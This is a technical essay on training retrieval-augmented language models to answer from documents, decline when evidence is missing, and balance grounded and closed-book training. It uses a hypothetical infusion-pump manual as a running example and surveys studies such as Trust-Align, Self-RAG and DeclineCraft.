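I think the RAFT results are compatible with the KAFT experiments, in which training on answers that didn't follow from their passages made models ignore documents. The KAFT tests changed the facts in the passage, so a model answering from memory would get the answer wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the passage and the memorised answer agree, so a model scores the same whichever it uses. A RAFT model could therefore have come to rely less on its documents without scoring lower. The difference would appear when a document no longer matched what the model had memorised, such as after a manufacturer revised a manual.

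### Answering from memory

KAFT used the second target, the pretrained model's own closed-book answer. This target is much safer than the expert's answer because it requires no facts that the model lacks, but it still trains the model to guess when a question is about an unfamiliar pump.

Refusing every time also loses correct answers, because models are often right without sufficient documents. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others came from the model's memory. Still others combined the documents with memory. For example, one question was which role an actress from a particular film had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents named the film's actresses, but the model had to know the role.

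*Divide-Then-Align* (2025) turns this into a training rule. It sorts questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it, and trains the model to refuse only when neither is true. Applying the rule to specialist equipment requires testing the model's recall of each claim, as in Becker and colleagues' method. Few facts about the Corvane 3 would pass this test, but any claim that does can stay in the answer, preferably marked as general knowledge rather than as information from the manual.

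### Refusals that the model did not learn

Joren and colleagues tried to train a model to refuse, without success. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets in which answers require facts from several passages. They tried three versions of the training data. The first kept every reference answer. The second replaced 400 answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". The third also replaced 400 answers, but only for questions whose documents were insufficient.

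| Training | MuSiQue: declined | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: declined | HotpotQA: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.8% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers | 0% | 68.6% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 400 random refusals | 1.2% | 75.8% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 400 refusals for insufficient documents | 2.2% | 74.8% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

Even the models trained on refusals refused to answer far less often than the original model. All the fine-tuned models gave many more wrong answers than refusals.

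The set-up partly explains this. According to the automatic labels, only 44% of the 2,000 HotpotQA questions used for training had sufficient documents, which leaves about 1,120 that did not. Changing the answers to 400 of these to refusals left about 720 that still demonstrated an answer the documents didn't support, so the training data had almost twice as many examples of answering in that situation as of refusing. Becker and colleagues found much the same with closed-book training, where refusals had little effect while the other answers still taught the model to guess.

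Joren and colleagues also report that training was unstable, and they kept whichever saved version gave the most correct answers. A refusal never counts as correct, so that choice favours versions that seldom refuse. The experiment shows that adding some refusals to a noisy dataset doesn't work, but we can infer much less from it about a dataset in which every prompt without the evidence has a refusal.

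### Refusals that the model learned too well

Song and colleagues built Trust-Align, a dataset of that cleaner sort. They started from about 10,000 questions and combined each with different sets of relevant and irrelevant documents. To make unanswerable prompts, they chose documents similar to the ones that held the answer. The preferred response to every unanswerable prompt was a refusal, and GPT-4 wrote the other preferred responses from the reference claims. To get the rejected responses, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, collected its mistakes and kept the worst. They then trained models on about 19,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation.

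When fine-tuned without the unanswerable prompts, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B answered every question in ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, though only 64% were answerable from the supplied documents. When fine-tuned with those prompts, they answered 65% and 56% of the questions, respectively.

Preference training wasn't essential for learning when to refuse. Song and colleagues score refusals by averaging an F1 score for answering and an F1 score for refusing. On ASQA, a model that answers every question gets 39. Llama 3 8B scored 66.1 after SFT alone and 65.5 after preference training, which mostly improved the citations. A likely reason SFT worked here but failed for Joren and colleagues is that the labels here were consistent and there were more of them, though the models and tasks also differed.

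A score of 66 still leaves many mistakes, and a later test shows where some of them occur. For *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search only the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern features that the wiki documented later, such as copper horse armour. An answer from memory counts if it is right. A correct abstention must acknowledge that the information is missing.

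The next figures are for a single search that returned five passages. The attempt rates of the two Qwen models are derived from their accuracy scores.

| Model | Unanswerable: correctly declined | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| The same after Trust-Align | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
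| The same after Trust-Align | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking disabled | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |

Trust-Align made the small 3B model much better at declining questions that the documents could not answer, but the model then gave fewer than half as many useful answers. It also declined 395 answerable questions. The original model's accuracy on these was 43.2%, not far below its 49.1% overall, so the refusals were not well targeted at questions the model would have gotten wrong.

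Thakur and colleagues caution that the comparison is not quite fair, because Trust-Align trains a model to refuse whenever the documents lack the answer, while DeclineCraft also accepts an answer from memory. That difference can't explain most of the refusals. The search returned the passage behind the question in 91% of answerable cases, so at most 63 of the 700 prompts lacked it, and at least 332 of the 395 refusals were responses to prompts that contained it. The model seems to have learned that refusing is often right without learning when, at least on material unlike its training data.

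Refusal training can also generalize poorly to new questions when the model answers without documents. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) tested R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to answer the questions it knows and abstain on the rest. After they trained Llama 3 8B this way on one set of factual questions, its accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on similar questions and from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA. Their own method samples ten answers to each question and uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for marking an answer as sure only if at least half of the ten agree with it. With this method, accuracy on TriviaQA was 61.7%.

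Before training a model to refuse, a developer should test how well an instruction works. Thakur and colleagues gave nine model set-ups one passage and an instruction to answer only from the context. The set-ups declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, but the right passage was present for only 46% of those, so many of these refusals followed the instruction correctly. Gemma 4 31B's row in the table suggests that a better base model may help more than refusal training, though Gemma is much larger than the Trust-Align models.

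Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, allowing up to two further searches lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% on average and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than a point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B had correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same, and answered. Training prompts that call for a refusal should therefore include near misses like that page or the Corvane 2 manual. If they contain only cleaning guides, the model may learn to refuse only when the text is obviously irrelevant.

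The wording of the refusal also matters. When Thakur and colleagues asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed and that the armour therefore gave zero points. The model had no basis for this, because its sources predated the item. If a nurse asks about a code that the supplied pages don't list, the demonstrated answer should say that the pages don't list it, rather than that the Corvane 3 has no such code.

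### Naming the gap

A bare refusal omits whatever the documents do support. Suppose the prompt includes the page on alarm codes but not the page on clearing alarms. To give the expert's full answer, the model would have to recall the three-second reset from memory, but a refusal would withhold the meaning of E-47, which the nurse needs now. The better demonstration gives the part the documents support and says exactly what is missing.

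| Evidence | Demonstrated answer |
| --- | --- |
| Partial: alarm codes only | E-47 on the Corvane 3 means a downstream occlusion, so something is blocking the line to the patient. Relieve the pressure before you clear the blockage. These pages don't say how to clear the code; look for the section on clearing alarms. |
| Ambiguous: loose sheet with no model number | E-47 on the Corvane 3 means a downstream occlusion. I have a sheet on clearing alarms, but it doesn't say which Corvane it covers, so check the Corvane 3 manual before you follow it. |
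| Missing: battery faults and cleaning | These pages don't say what E-47 means on the Corvane 3. Check the alarm codes in the manual or call the equipment department. |

The advice about pressure in the first row is general knowledge, so it stays only if the base model passed the recall test on it. The last row is short because the model can't link the alarm to a blockage without the code table, so any advice about clamps would be a guess, even though it would be correct.

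If an answer names the missing material, such as "the section on clearing alarms", software can also use that phrase to run a second search, which it can't do with "I don't know".

There is little direct evidence for this target. The closest comes from Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what information is missing. In Thakur and colleagues' test, it correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones, a better balance than Trust-Align's. But with Abstain-R1's own prompt template, the base model, without this training, already scored 75.7% and 75.9%. The training itself therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3. Abstain-R1 was also trained without retrieved documents, and the test doesn't measure whether it correctly identified the missing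 information.

Partial answers take more work to write than refusals, but the claim table from the infusion pump record makes them easier. Once the table lists a page for each claim, the developer can remove a page from the prompt and see which claims to cut from the answer and what missing information to mention.

### Making the judgement explicit

In all these demonstrations, the model must assess whether the evidence is sufficient before it starts writing, and the output doesn't show the result of that assessment. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, train the model to write its assessment down using special tokens added to its vocabulary. The two that matter most here are a relevance token, which marks a passage as relevant or irrelevant, and a support token, which marks a sentence of the answer as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the passage. Other tokens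 mark whether to search and how useful the answer is.

GPT-4 labels between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each type of token, and a 7-billion-parameter critic model learns to imitate the labels. The critic then goes through 150,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs, retrieves passages where they would help, and inserts the tokens. The final model trains on the result with ordinary SFT, except that the loss excludes the retrieved passages. It produces the tokens itself, so it doesn't need the critic after training.

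In use, the model drafts a separate continuation from each retrieved passage. The system ranks the drafts by adding to each one's probability a critic score,

$$S = w_{\text{rel}}\, s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\, s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\, s_{\text{use}}$$

where each $s$ is the normalised probability of the best token of its type, such as "fully supported", and the weights $w$ are 1, 1 and 0.5 by default. Raising the weight on support improved the precision of the citations and made the text less fluent. A developer can make that trade without retraining.

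None of this makes the model abstain. If every passage is useless, the drafts might have support scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the ranking will still pick the one with 0.20. The training answers don't demonstrate refusal either, because the critic adds tokens to the original answer without changing its wording. When Song and colleagues ran the released Self-RAG models with their default settings, both sizes answered all 948 ASQA questions, including the 338 that the documents couldn't answer. Asai and colleagues describe a stricter option that discards any sentence the model marks as unsupported. With expert data, I would use that option and write the demonstrations so that an "irrelevant" or "not supported" judgement leads to a refusal or a statement of what the documents don't cover.

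A developer can borrow the idea without adding new tokens. The demonstration can begin with a line such as "Evidence: partial; no page on clearing alarms", which the finished system hides from the nurse. Because the line comes first, the model generates the rest of the answer conditioned on that assessment. KAFT's labels came after the answer, where they could not influence it. The line also makes errors easier to trace, because a reviewer can see whether the model misjudged the evidence or judged it correctly and answered anyway.

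### What a wrong answer costs

Whether to answer from memory, refuse or take a chance depends on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong answer $-c$ and a refusal 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth more than refusing when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

This gives a threshold of 50% at $c = 1$ and the 90% of the previous section at $c = 9$.

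In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions from nurses, the documents answer 700, and the model gets 95% of these right. Another 150 are about general matters that the documents don't cover but that were covered in the model's training, and it gets 80% of those right. For the last 150, the answer is in neither the documents nor the training, and the model's guesses are right 10% of the time.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 9$ | $c = 20$ |
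| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 800 | 200 | **780** | 600 | −1,000 | −3,200 |
| Answer from documents or memory | 785 | 65 | 779 | **720** | 200 | −515 |
| Answer only from documents | 665 | 35 | 662 | 630 | **350** | −35 |
| Answer only 400 of the 700 | 380 | 20 | 378 | 360 | 200 | −20 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

No policy is best at every value of $c$. Guessing is best only when mistakes carry almost no penalty, as in a pub quiz. DeclineCraft rewards the second policy and Trust-Align teaches the third. These two tie at $c = 4$, where the threshold is exactly 80%. Trust-Align's rule is too strict when $c$ is lower, and DeclineCraft's is too generous when $c$ is higher. For narrow specialist questions, the middle group almost disappears, so the two rules give nearly the same result.

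The fourth row represents a model that has learned to refuse too readily. It never has the best score. At $c = 20$ it loses less than the policy of answering only from documents, but at that value even answers from the documents aren't reliable enough, and the system should hand every question to a person.

Refusals aren't really free, since a nurse may have to leave a stopped pump and find the manual. If a refusal costs $r$, the condition becomes

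$$p > \frac{c - r}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 9$ and $r = 1$, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%. A partial answer reduces the loss from not answering in full, which makes a high threshold more acceptable.

The demonstrations set a confidence threshold for answering, even if the developer did not choose one. If the recall test accepts a claim when the base model gets it right four times in five, the model learns a threshold of about 80% for every kind of question. A hospital might want 95% for doses and 60% for cleaning advice. Joren and colleagues allow for such differences by making the decision outside the model. They use a small logistic regression to predict errors from an automatic label of whether the documents are sufficient and the model's own estimate that its answer is right. The system withholds an answer when the resulting score is too low. Compared with using the model's confidence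 alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to about 10 percentage points on HotpotQA, but made no difference for Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue. The developer can change the cut-off for each type of question without retraining the model, provided that someone has checked how often answers at each score are right.

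## Mixing training with and without documents

Some prompts contain no documents. A nurse may ask the hospital's assistant what an occlusion is, or ask it to draft a handover note, and the system may not need to search. Training only on grounded demonstrations leaves out such prompts, so developers usually mix in examples without documents. They have to decide how many to include and what they should contain.

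### The same answers with and without passages

The cleanest comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, discussed in the first section, who trained three base models on the same answers with and without passages. They used about 29,000 examples from the Self-RAG training data. The table gives each version's average score on the eleven test sets, with passages supplied during testing.

| Base model | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
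| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The gains were largest where passages contained altered facts, at 12 to 21 points, but Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 60.0 to 54.2. When the researchers trained small adapters on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, passages still added about five points on average, so the benefit isn't limited to small models. The benefit shrank as the number of retrieved passages rose towards 20. Lee and colleagues, whose training data had no deliberate distractors, suspect that a model trained to rely on its passages is also easier to mislead with irrelevant ones.

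Two measurements suggest that training with passages changed how the model works. When Llama 3.1 8B answered Natural Questions, the passage received more attention than any other part of the text for 60.6% of generated tokens after training with passages, and for 23.6% after training without them. The version trained without passages attended most often to its own earlier words. High attention doesn't prove that a model used the text. The second measurement helps because it compares the model's internal states on the same question with and without a passage. A similarity of 1 means that the passage made no difference. The average was 0.55 for the version trained with passages and 0.83 for the other.

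Lee and colleagues placed each passage inside the model's response, just before the sentence it supported. Putting the passages in the user's prompt, as most RAG systems do, worked almost as well (an average of 61.2 against 61.5 for Llama 3.1 8B). Including the passages in the loss lowered the average to 55.9 with passages in the response and 50.3 with passages in the prompt, both worse than training with no passages.

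The ranking reversed when the test included no passage, with the version trained with passages now less accurate. It may have forgotten things, or the other version may have learned more from the training answers.

### Training on false facts

To see what a model stores from each kind of training, Lee and colleagues trained one on false claims, which it could not have known already. GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question, then a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words to support it. For true-or-false questions, the researchers flipped the answer. In a new session, GPT-4o read each passage and chose which of the two answers the passage supported, and the researchers kept only the examples where it chose the false one. This gave about 29,000 examples for $78.

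They trained four versions of the model, using either true or false answers, each with or without passages. They then had GPT-5 turn 1,000 of the examples into fill-in-the-blank questions and asked each version for both the true and the false facts, with and without a passage.

Two versions were trained on false answers, one with passages and one without. When tested without a passage, the version trained without passages had lost much of its knowledge of the true facts and had memorised the false ones well. The version trained with passages gave more true answers and fewer false ones. When a passage was available, training with passages gave higher accuracy whether the passage was true or false.

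Both versions imitated the same false answers, so the passages caused the difference between them, as expected from the first section's argument about the two loss functions. The experiment is close to a direct test of whether documents protect a model from answers it couldn't have given itself.

This experiment doesn't quite test what a developer with expert data needs to know. It used false facts, which contradict something the model knows, whereas the Corvane 3's alarm pressure of 450 mmHg is simply new to it. The questions also covered the same facts as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't measure whether passages prevent the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found to knowledge of facts outside the training data. It doesn't count fabrications either, so it is still unclear how much a document in the training prompt reduces confident guessing on unfamiliar questions. Every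 passage supported its answer, so the result may not hold for data with context noise.

An earlier version of the paper, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, comes closer in one respect because it includes training on wholly new synthetic facts. In ordinary tests with passages, training on false facts gave an average of 53.6, between the averages for familiar and new facts reported in the first section. But all of these models were trained with passages, so the results don't show what the passages prevented.

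A better experiment would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same unfamiliar answers, one with documents and one without. The researchers would then test both copies without documents, using questions about facts the original model knew that were absent from the fine-tuning data to measure forgetting, and questions about things neither copy could know to measure fabrication.

### How dependence grows with relevant documents

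Lee and colleagues compared prompts with and without passages, which changes the prompt's length as well as its content. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) kept the number of documents fixed and changed only how many were relevant. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each training prompt had eight documents, of which none, four or all eight supported the right answer. The other documents came from questions in another subject.

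They tested the models on new questions with three kinds of prompt: eight supporting documents, eight documents that steered the model towards a wrong answer, or no documents. The table gives the average accuracy over the four subjects, in percent. Each cell shows the results of training with 0, 4 and 8 relevant documents, in that order.

| Model | Tested with no documents | Supporting documents | Conflicting documents |
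| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 28.6 → 26.1 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 72.9 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 11.0 → 8.9 |
| 1.7B | 40.6 → 39.3 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 81.2 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 22.6 → 17.7 |
| 4B | 54.4 → 51.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.6 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.2 → 22.3 |
| 8B | 57.6 → 56.4 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 88.7 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.6 → 23.5 |
| 14B | 64.7 → 62.3 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 30.2 → 28.5 |

Models trained with more relevant documents were less accurate without documents at every model size, although the trend for the 8B model was not statistically significant. The researchers call this dependence on documents "context addiction".

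Averaged over the five models, increasing the number of relevant documents from four to eight raised accuracy by only 0.1 points when supporting documents were supplied, and lowered it by 2.4 points when none were. This is another reason to include distractors, which in this experiment preserved some closed-book accuracy with almost no loss of accuracy when supporting documents were supplied.

Models fine-tuned with documents score lower on closed-book questions than models fine-tuned on questions alone, partly because they miss gains from fine-tuning. Without documents, the 4B model scored 50.0% before any fine-tuning, 55.8% after fine-tuning on questions alone, and 49.1% after fine-tuning with eight relevant documents. Fine-tuning with documents lowered its original score by only 0.9 points, but it missed a gain of 5.8 points. The 14B model lost more of its original ability, falling from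 63.5% before fine-tuning to 58.4%.

An unfamiliar prompt format could also have caused the drop, since these models had always seen eight documents in training. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the closed-book test with eight irrelevant documents in the prompt. The models trained on relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points below those trained on irrelevant ones, so the format doesn't explain the difference.

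In the last column, the researchers count following a conflicting document as a failure, but a hospital that has revised its manual wants its model to follow the new version. The 14B model's drop from 43.0% to 28.5% is therefore a drawback only when the documents are less reliable than the model.

The "documents" in this study were also single sentences that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote to support a particular answer, and all eight totaled roughly 200 tokens. Real manual pages are longer and less helpful, so the size of the effect may be different with them.

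### Where the training updates go

A short proof in the same paper explains why a document can leave less for the weights to store. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about the task that the weights must hold for the model's average error to stay at or below $\rho$, when the model can read a context of size $k$. For any larger context that contains the smaller one, of size $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

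This is because a model with the larger context can always ignore the extra text and predict exactly as before. The proof shows that less storage can be enough, but not that training will find such a solution. In experiments with small models and artificial tasks, dependence on worked examples in the prompt grew steadily for operations on bits and strings, but not for modular arithmetic or a simple cipher. Uzunoglu and colleagues think that dependence develops when the context offers an easier solution than learning the rule. When a manual page states the exact figure, copying it is a very easy solution.

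They also looked at which weights the training tried to change. Besides attention layers, these models have feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of the stored knowledge. At each training step, the gradient determines how strongly the optimiser pushes each weight. The researchers tracked the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{feed-forward}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{attention}} \rVert}$$

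where $g$ is the gradient for one kind of layer, averaged over the network. Training with eight relevant documents gave a lower ratio than training with none in all 20 combinations of model and subject, and the difference was significant in 19. The documents therefore shifted the balance of the updates towards attention. The ratio doesn't measure how much the model stored, since both gradients could shrink together.

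A further test gives stronger evidence that the kind of layer matters. The researchers trained the three smallest models with eight relevant documents, updating only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The table gives the accuracy of attention-only training minus that of feed-forward-only training, in percentage points.

| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Conflicting documents |
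| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| 1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| 4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

Attention-only training made all three models follow the documents more, whether that helped or hurt. The closed-book differences were small, and only the 4B model's was significant.

This does not necessarily contradict Kaplan and colleagues, who protected old facts by updating only the attention layers. They trained a model on closed-book facts and compared its accuracy before and after. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared two kinds of training, and the feed-forward version may have learned more about the subject. Attention-only training could therefore suit a model that will always have documents, although nobody has tested it on long expert answers.

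### The cost to ordinary requests

A model can also lose some of its ability to handle open-ended requests, such as writing an email. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, on questions with retrieved passages and on news articles to summarise. GPT-4 rated its replies to ordinary instructions, and automatic scores measured how closely its answers on the document tasks kept to the documents. All scores run from 0 to 1.

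| Further training | Ordinary instructions | Faithfulness of summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness of short extracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Document tasks only | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Document tasks and ordinary instructions | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| The mixture, then 2,000 selected replies | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Mixing in ordinary instructions recovered most of the loss and barely reduced faithfulness. For the last row, the researchers sampled several replies per prompt from the mixed model, scored them, and trained briefly on the best. The gain in faithfulness may be overstated, because they used the same kind of automatic score to select the replies and to grade the result.

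Much of the damage probably came from the terse style of the training answers. The average answer was 6 tokens long in one document dataset and 23 in another, compared with 305 in the instruction data. When Wu and colleagues looked only at test replies whose length had barely changed, the instruction score fell by 22% instead of 37%. Expert answers written in full sentences should do less harm, although length doesn't explain the whole drop.

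Training in stages also worked badly in the reverse order. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on document tasks first and ordinary instructions second, its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. This fits the decline in context reliance that Goyal and colleagues saw during ordinary instruction tuning. Mixing the two kinds of data is safer than finishing with either one.

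Later studies are more encouraging. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that Lee and colleagues trained with passages averaged 68.4 on general benchmarks, and the version they trained without passages averaged 68.2. *When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a long-context Llama 3 model separately on five datasets and tested it on short tasks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Training on the three datasets of long texts gave averages of 57.8 to 58.3, while training on the two datasets of short conversations gave 53.4 and 57.5.

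Most questions in these benchmarks have a single right answer, however, so they don't test whether a model can still write a good handover note. The 2024 result is still the best evidence here on open-ended requests, though it comes from one old model trained on very short answers.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model can retain very common knowledge after training on long texts. Without a document, their model named 92.5% of capital cities correctly after training on long texts and 90.6% after training on short conversations. The closed-book losses in the other two studies may therefore involve mostly less familiar facts.

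### One mixed model or two specialists

Lee and colleagues kept the total number of training examples fixed and varied the share that included passages from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. A larger share generally improved accuracy with passages and slightly reduced it without them. An even split gave the best balance.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar ratio by a different method. They told their models that a Chinese city was now in the United States, then asked whether it was in China. The model trained only on short conversations gave the real-world answer 99.8% of the time. The model trained only on long texts gave it 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give, so it wasn't reliably following the prompt either. Mixtures fell in between. An even split was best on a set of mathematics problems, but training entirely on long texts was best on a broad knowledge test. The datasets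 differed in content as well as length, and the researchers say they have no theory for choosing the ratio. An even split is a reasonable place to start, but neither study shows that it is optimal.

The alternative is to train two models, one with documents and one without, and send each prompt to one of them. Lee and colleagues used a simple router that picks the document-trained model if the prompt has a passage and the other model if it doesn't. This scored an average of 56.7 over nine test sets, with and without passages, compared with 55.6 for the best mixed model. With adapters, which let both models share one set of base weights, the router scored 54.5 and a single adapter trained on both kinds of data scored 53.0.

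The advantage is small, and the fixed total may explain some of it, because a model trained on an even mixture sees each kind of example half as often as the specialist does. The test also made routing easy because every prompt had either a relevant passage or no passage. A live search system nearly always returns something, so this router would send a general question to the document-trained model along with the pump's cleaning guide. To work well, the router would have to judge whether the passages are relevant, which requires recognising a retrieval failure.

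A third option is to use a single model with Wang and colleagues' indicator token, which marks prompts that depend on the supplied text. This requires a similar judgement about each prompt, and Lee and colleagues did not compare it with routing.

How much closed-book accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often the finished system has good documents. Suppose that training with relevant documents gains $G$ points when supporting documents are present and loses $L$ points when there are none. If a share $s$ of live questions comes with supporting documents and the rest come with nothing, the training pays off when

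$$sG > (1-s)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the Qwen3 table, training the 14B model with eight relevant documents instead of none gained 3.5 points on questions with supporting documents and lost 6.3 on questions without them, so it improves the overall score when more than 64% of questions have supporting documents. With four relevant documents, the loss was only 2.4 points and the threshold is 41%. The threshold for the 0.6B model trained with eight is 17%. For questions about the Corvane 3, $L$ is close to zero because a model that has never seen the manual can't answer them from memory.

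### What the examples without documents should contain

Lee and colleagues tested mixtures in which the examples without passages had the same kind of answers as the examples with them. This is fairly safe for general questions that a base model can mostly answer. If a developer did the same with expert answers, half the dataset would be closed-book training on unfamiliar facts.

The examples without documents should therefore use different questions, or different answers.

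| Prompt | Documents | Demonstrated answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My Corvane 3 is showing E-47. What should I do? | Manual pages and distractors | The expert's full answer |
| What is a downstream occlusion? | None | An explanation that the base model can already recall |
| Turn these notes into a handover message. | None | The message |
| How do I clear E-47 on a Corvane 3? | None | I need the Corvane 3 manual to answer that. Please add the section on clearing alarms. |

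The second and third rows preserve general knowledge and ordinary writing, and should make up most of the examples without documents. The last row needs fewer examples, for the reasons given in the section on missing documents, but without any, the model would see only confident answers to prompts without documents and might answer questions about the pump just as confidently.

The developer should also count tokens as well as examples. Many training programs average the loss over all the answer tokens in a batch, so long answers have more influence. If there are $n_g$ grounded examples with answers of average length $\ell_g$, and $n_c$ examples without documents with answers of average length $\ell_c$, the grounded share of the loss terms is

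$$\frac{n_g \ell_g}{n_g \ell_g + n_c \ell_c}$$

When the loss is averaged over all answer tokens, equal numbers of 100-token grounded answers and 300-token general answers give the grounded answers 25% of the weight. If the grounded answers have only 6 tokens, as in *Dancing in Chains*, and the instruction answers have 305, that share falls to about 2%. Averaging within each example first would make it 50% in both cases. A developer who copies a ratio from a paper may therefore train on quite a different mixture unless the answer lengths and averaging method also match.

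## Testing whether the trained model answers from its documents

Suppose the alarm codes page is in the prompt, and the model correctly tells a nurse that E-47 on a Corvane 3 means a downstream occlusion. The model may not have used the page. It could have memorised the code during fine-tuning, or inferred that a stopped pump probably has a blocked line. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and the difference only becomes apparent when the manufacturer revises the manual.

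### Removing and altering the passage

The simplest check is to remove the supplied page and ask the question again. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need the page, so that question can't be used to test whether the model relies on it. If the model now answers incorrectly or says the information is missing, the page probably made the difference. It is best to replace the page with an irrelevant one of similar length, as Uzunoglu and colleagues did, because leaving it out also changes the prompt's format.

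To test which source the model uses when it has both a page and a memory, the developer has to alter the page, for example by changing the reset from three seconds to six. Removing the page doesn't show this. An answer of six seconds means the model followed the page, and an answer of three means it used its memory. Any other figure is a misreading or a guess.

How the page presents the altered fact affects the result. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The tuned models were much less likely to accept a false fact stated briefly without support, but the difference nearly vanished when the same fact appeared in a coherent passage. A test built from bare contradictions could therefore underestimate how often a model would follow a real manual. The developer should change the figure everywhere it appears on an otherwise normal page.

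A more drastic approach is to test a model that has almost no memorised facts to draw on. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) produced such models by training them on anonymised text. Without a passage, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered 1.9% of SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 39.7% for the same model trained on ordinary text. When such a model answers correctly with a passage, it almost certainly got the answer from the passage. A developer could also use such a model to find test questions whose answers are easy to guess from the wording.

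### The test grid

Before fine-tuning, the developer asks the original model every test question several times without documents, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and keeps only the questions whose answers the model clearly knows or clearly doesn't know. After fine-tuning, the trained model answers each of these questions under five document conditions. Each cell in the table shows what the developer can conclude from a particular response.

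| Documents in the prompt | Original model knew the answer | Original model didn't know the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting page | Wrong answer: the model misread the page or has forgotten the fact | Wrong answer or refusal: the model can't find the fact or doesn't use the page |
| Supporting page and distractors | Error that was absent without distractors: poor selection | The same, with no memory to help |
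| Distractors only | Figure copied from a distractor: the model trusts any page it gets | Definite answer: fabrication |
| None | Wrong answer: forgetting | Wrong answer: fabrication. Right answer: a lucky guess or a memorised training answer |
| Altered page | Original answer: the model prefers its memory | Original answer: the model memorised it during fine-tuning |

Almost all questions about the Corvane 3 belong in the right-hand column, so the developer needs general questions about pumps to fill the left-hand one. Some of the unfamiliar questions should come from manuals that were not in the training data. If the model does well on the training manuals and badly on the others, it has memorised answers or learned the layout of particular manuals.

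A small test in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) shows why the conditions need separate scores. Each of five conditions had ten questions, and a correct abstention counted as a right answer. GPT-4o-mini, with no instruction to abstain, was right 62% of the time overall. It answered all ten questions correctly when the context was sufficient. But it also answered questions where it should have abstained: all ten when two sources contradicted each other, five when the prompt demanded a confident answer without evidence, and three when the context was on topic but lacked the answer. Ten questions per condition is too few for precise rates, and the model is old.

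### What each measure misses

Each of these five measures is useful, but none covers the whole grid, and a model can do well on any one of them for the wrong reason.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Share of questions answered correctly | Whether the answer came from the page or from memory |
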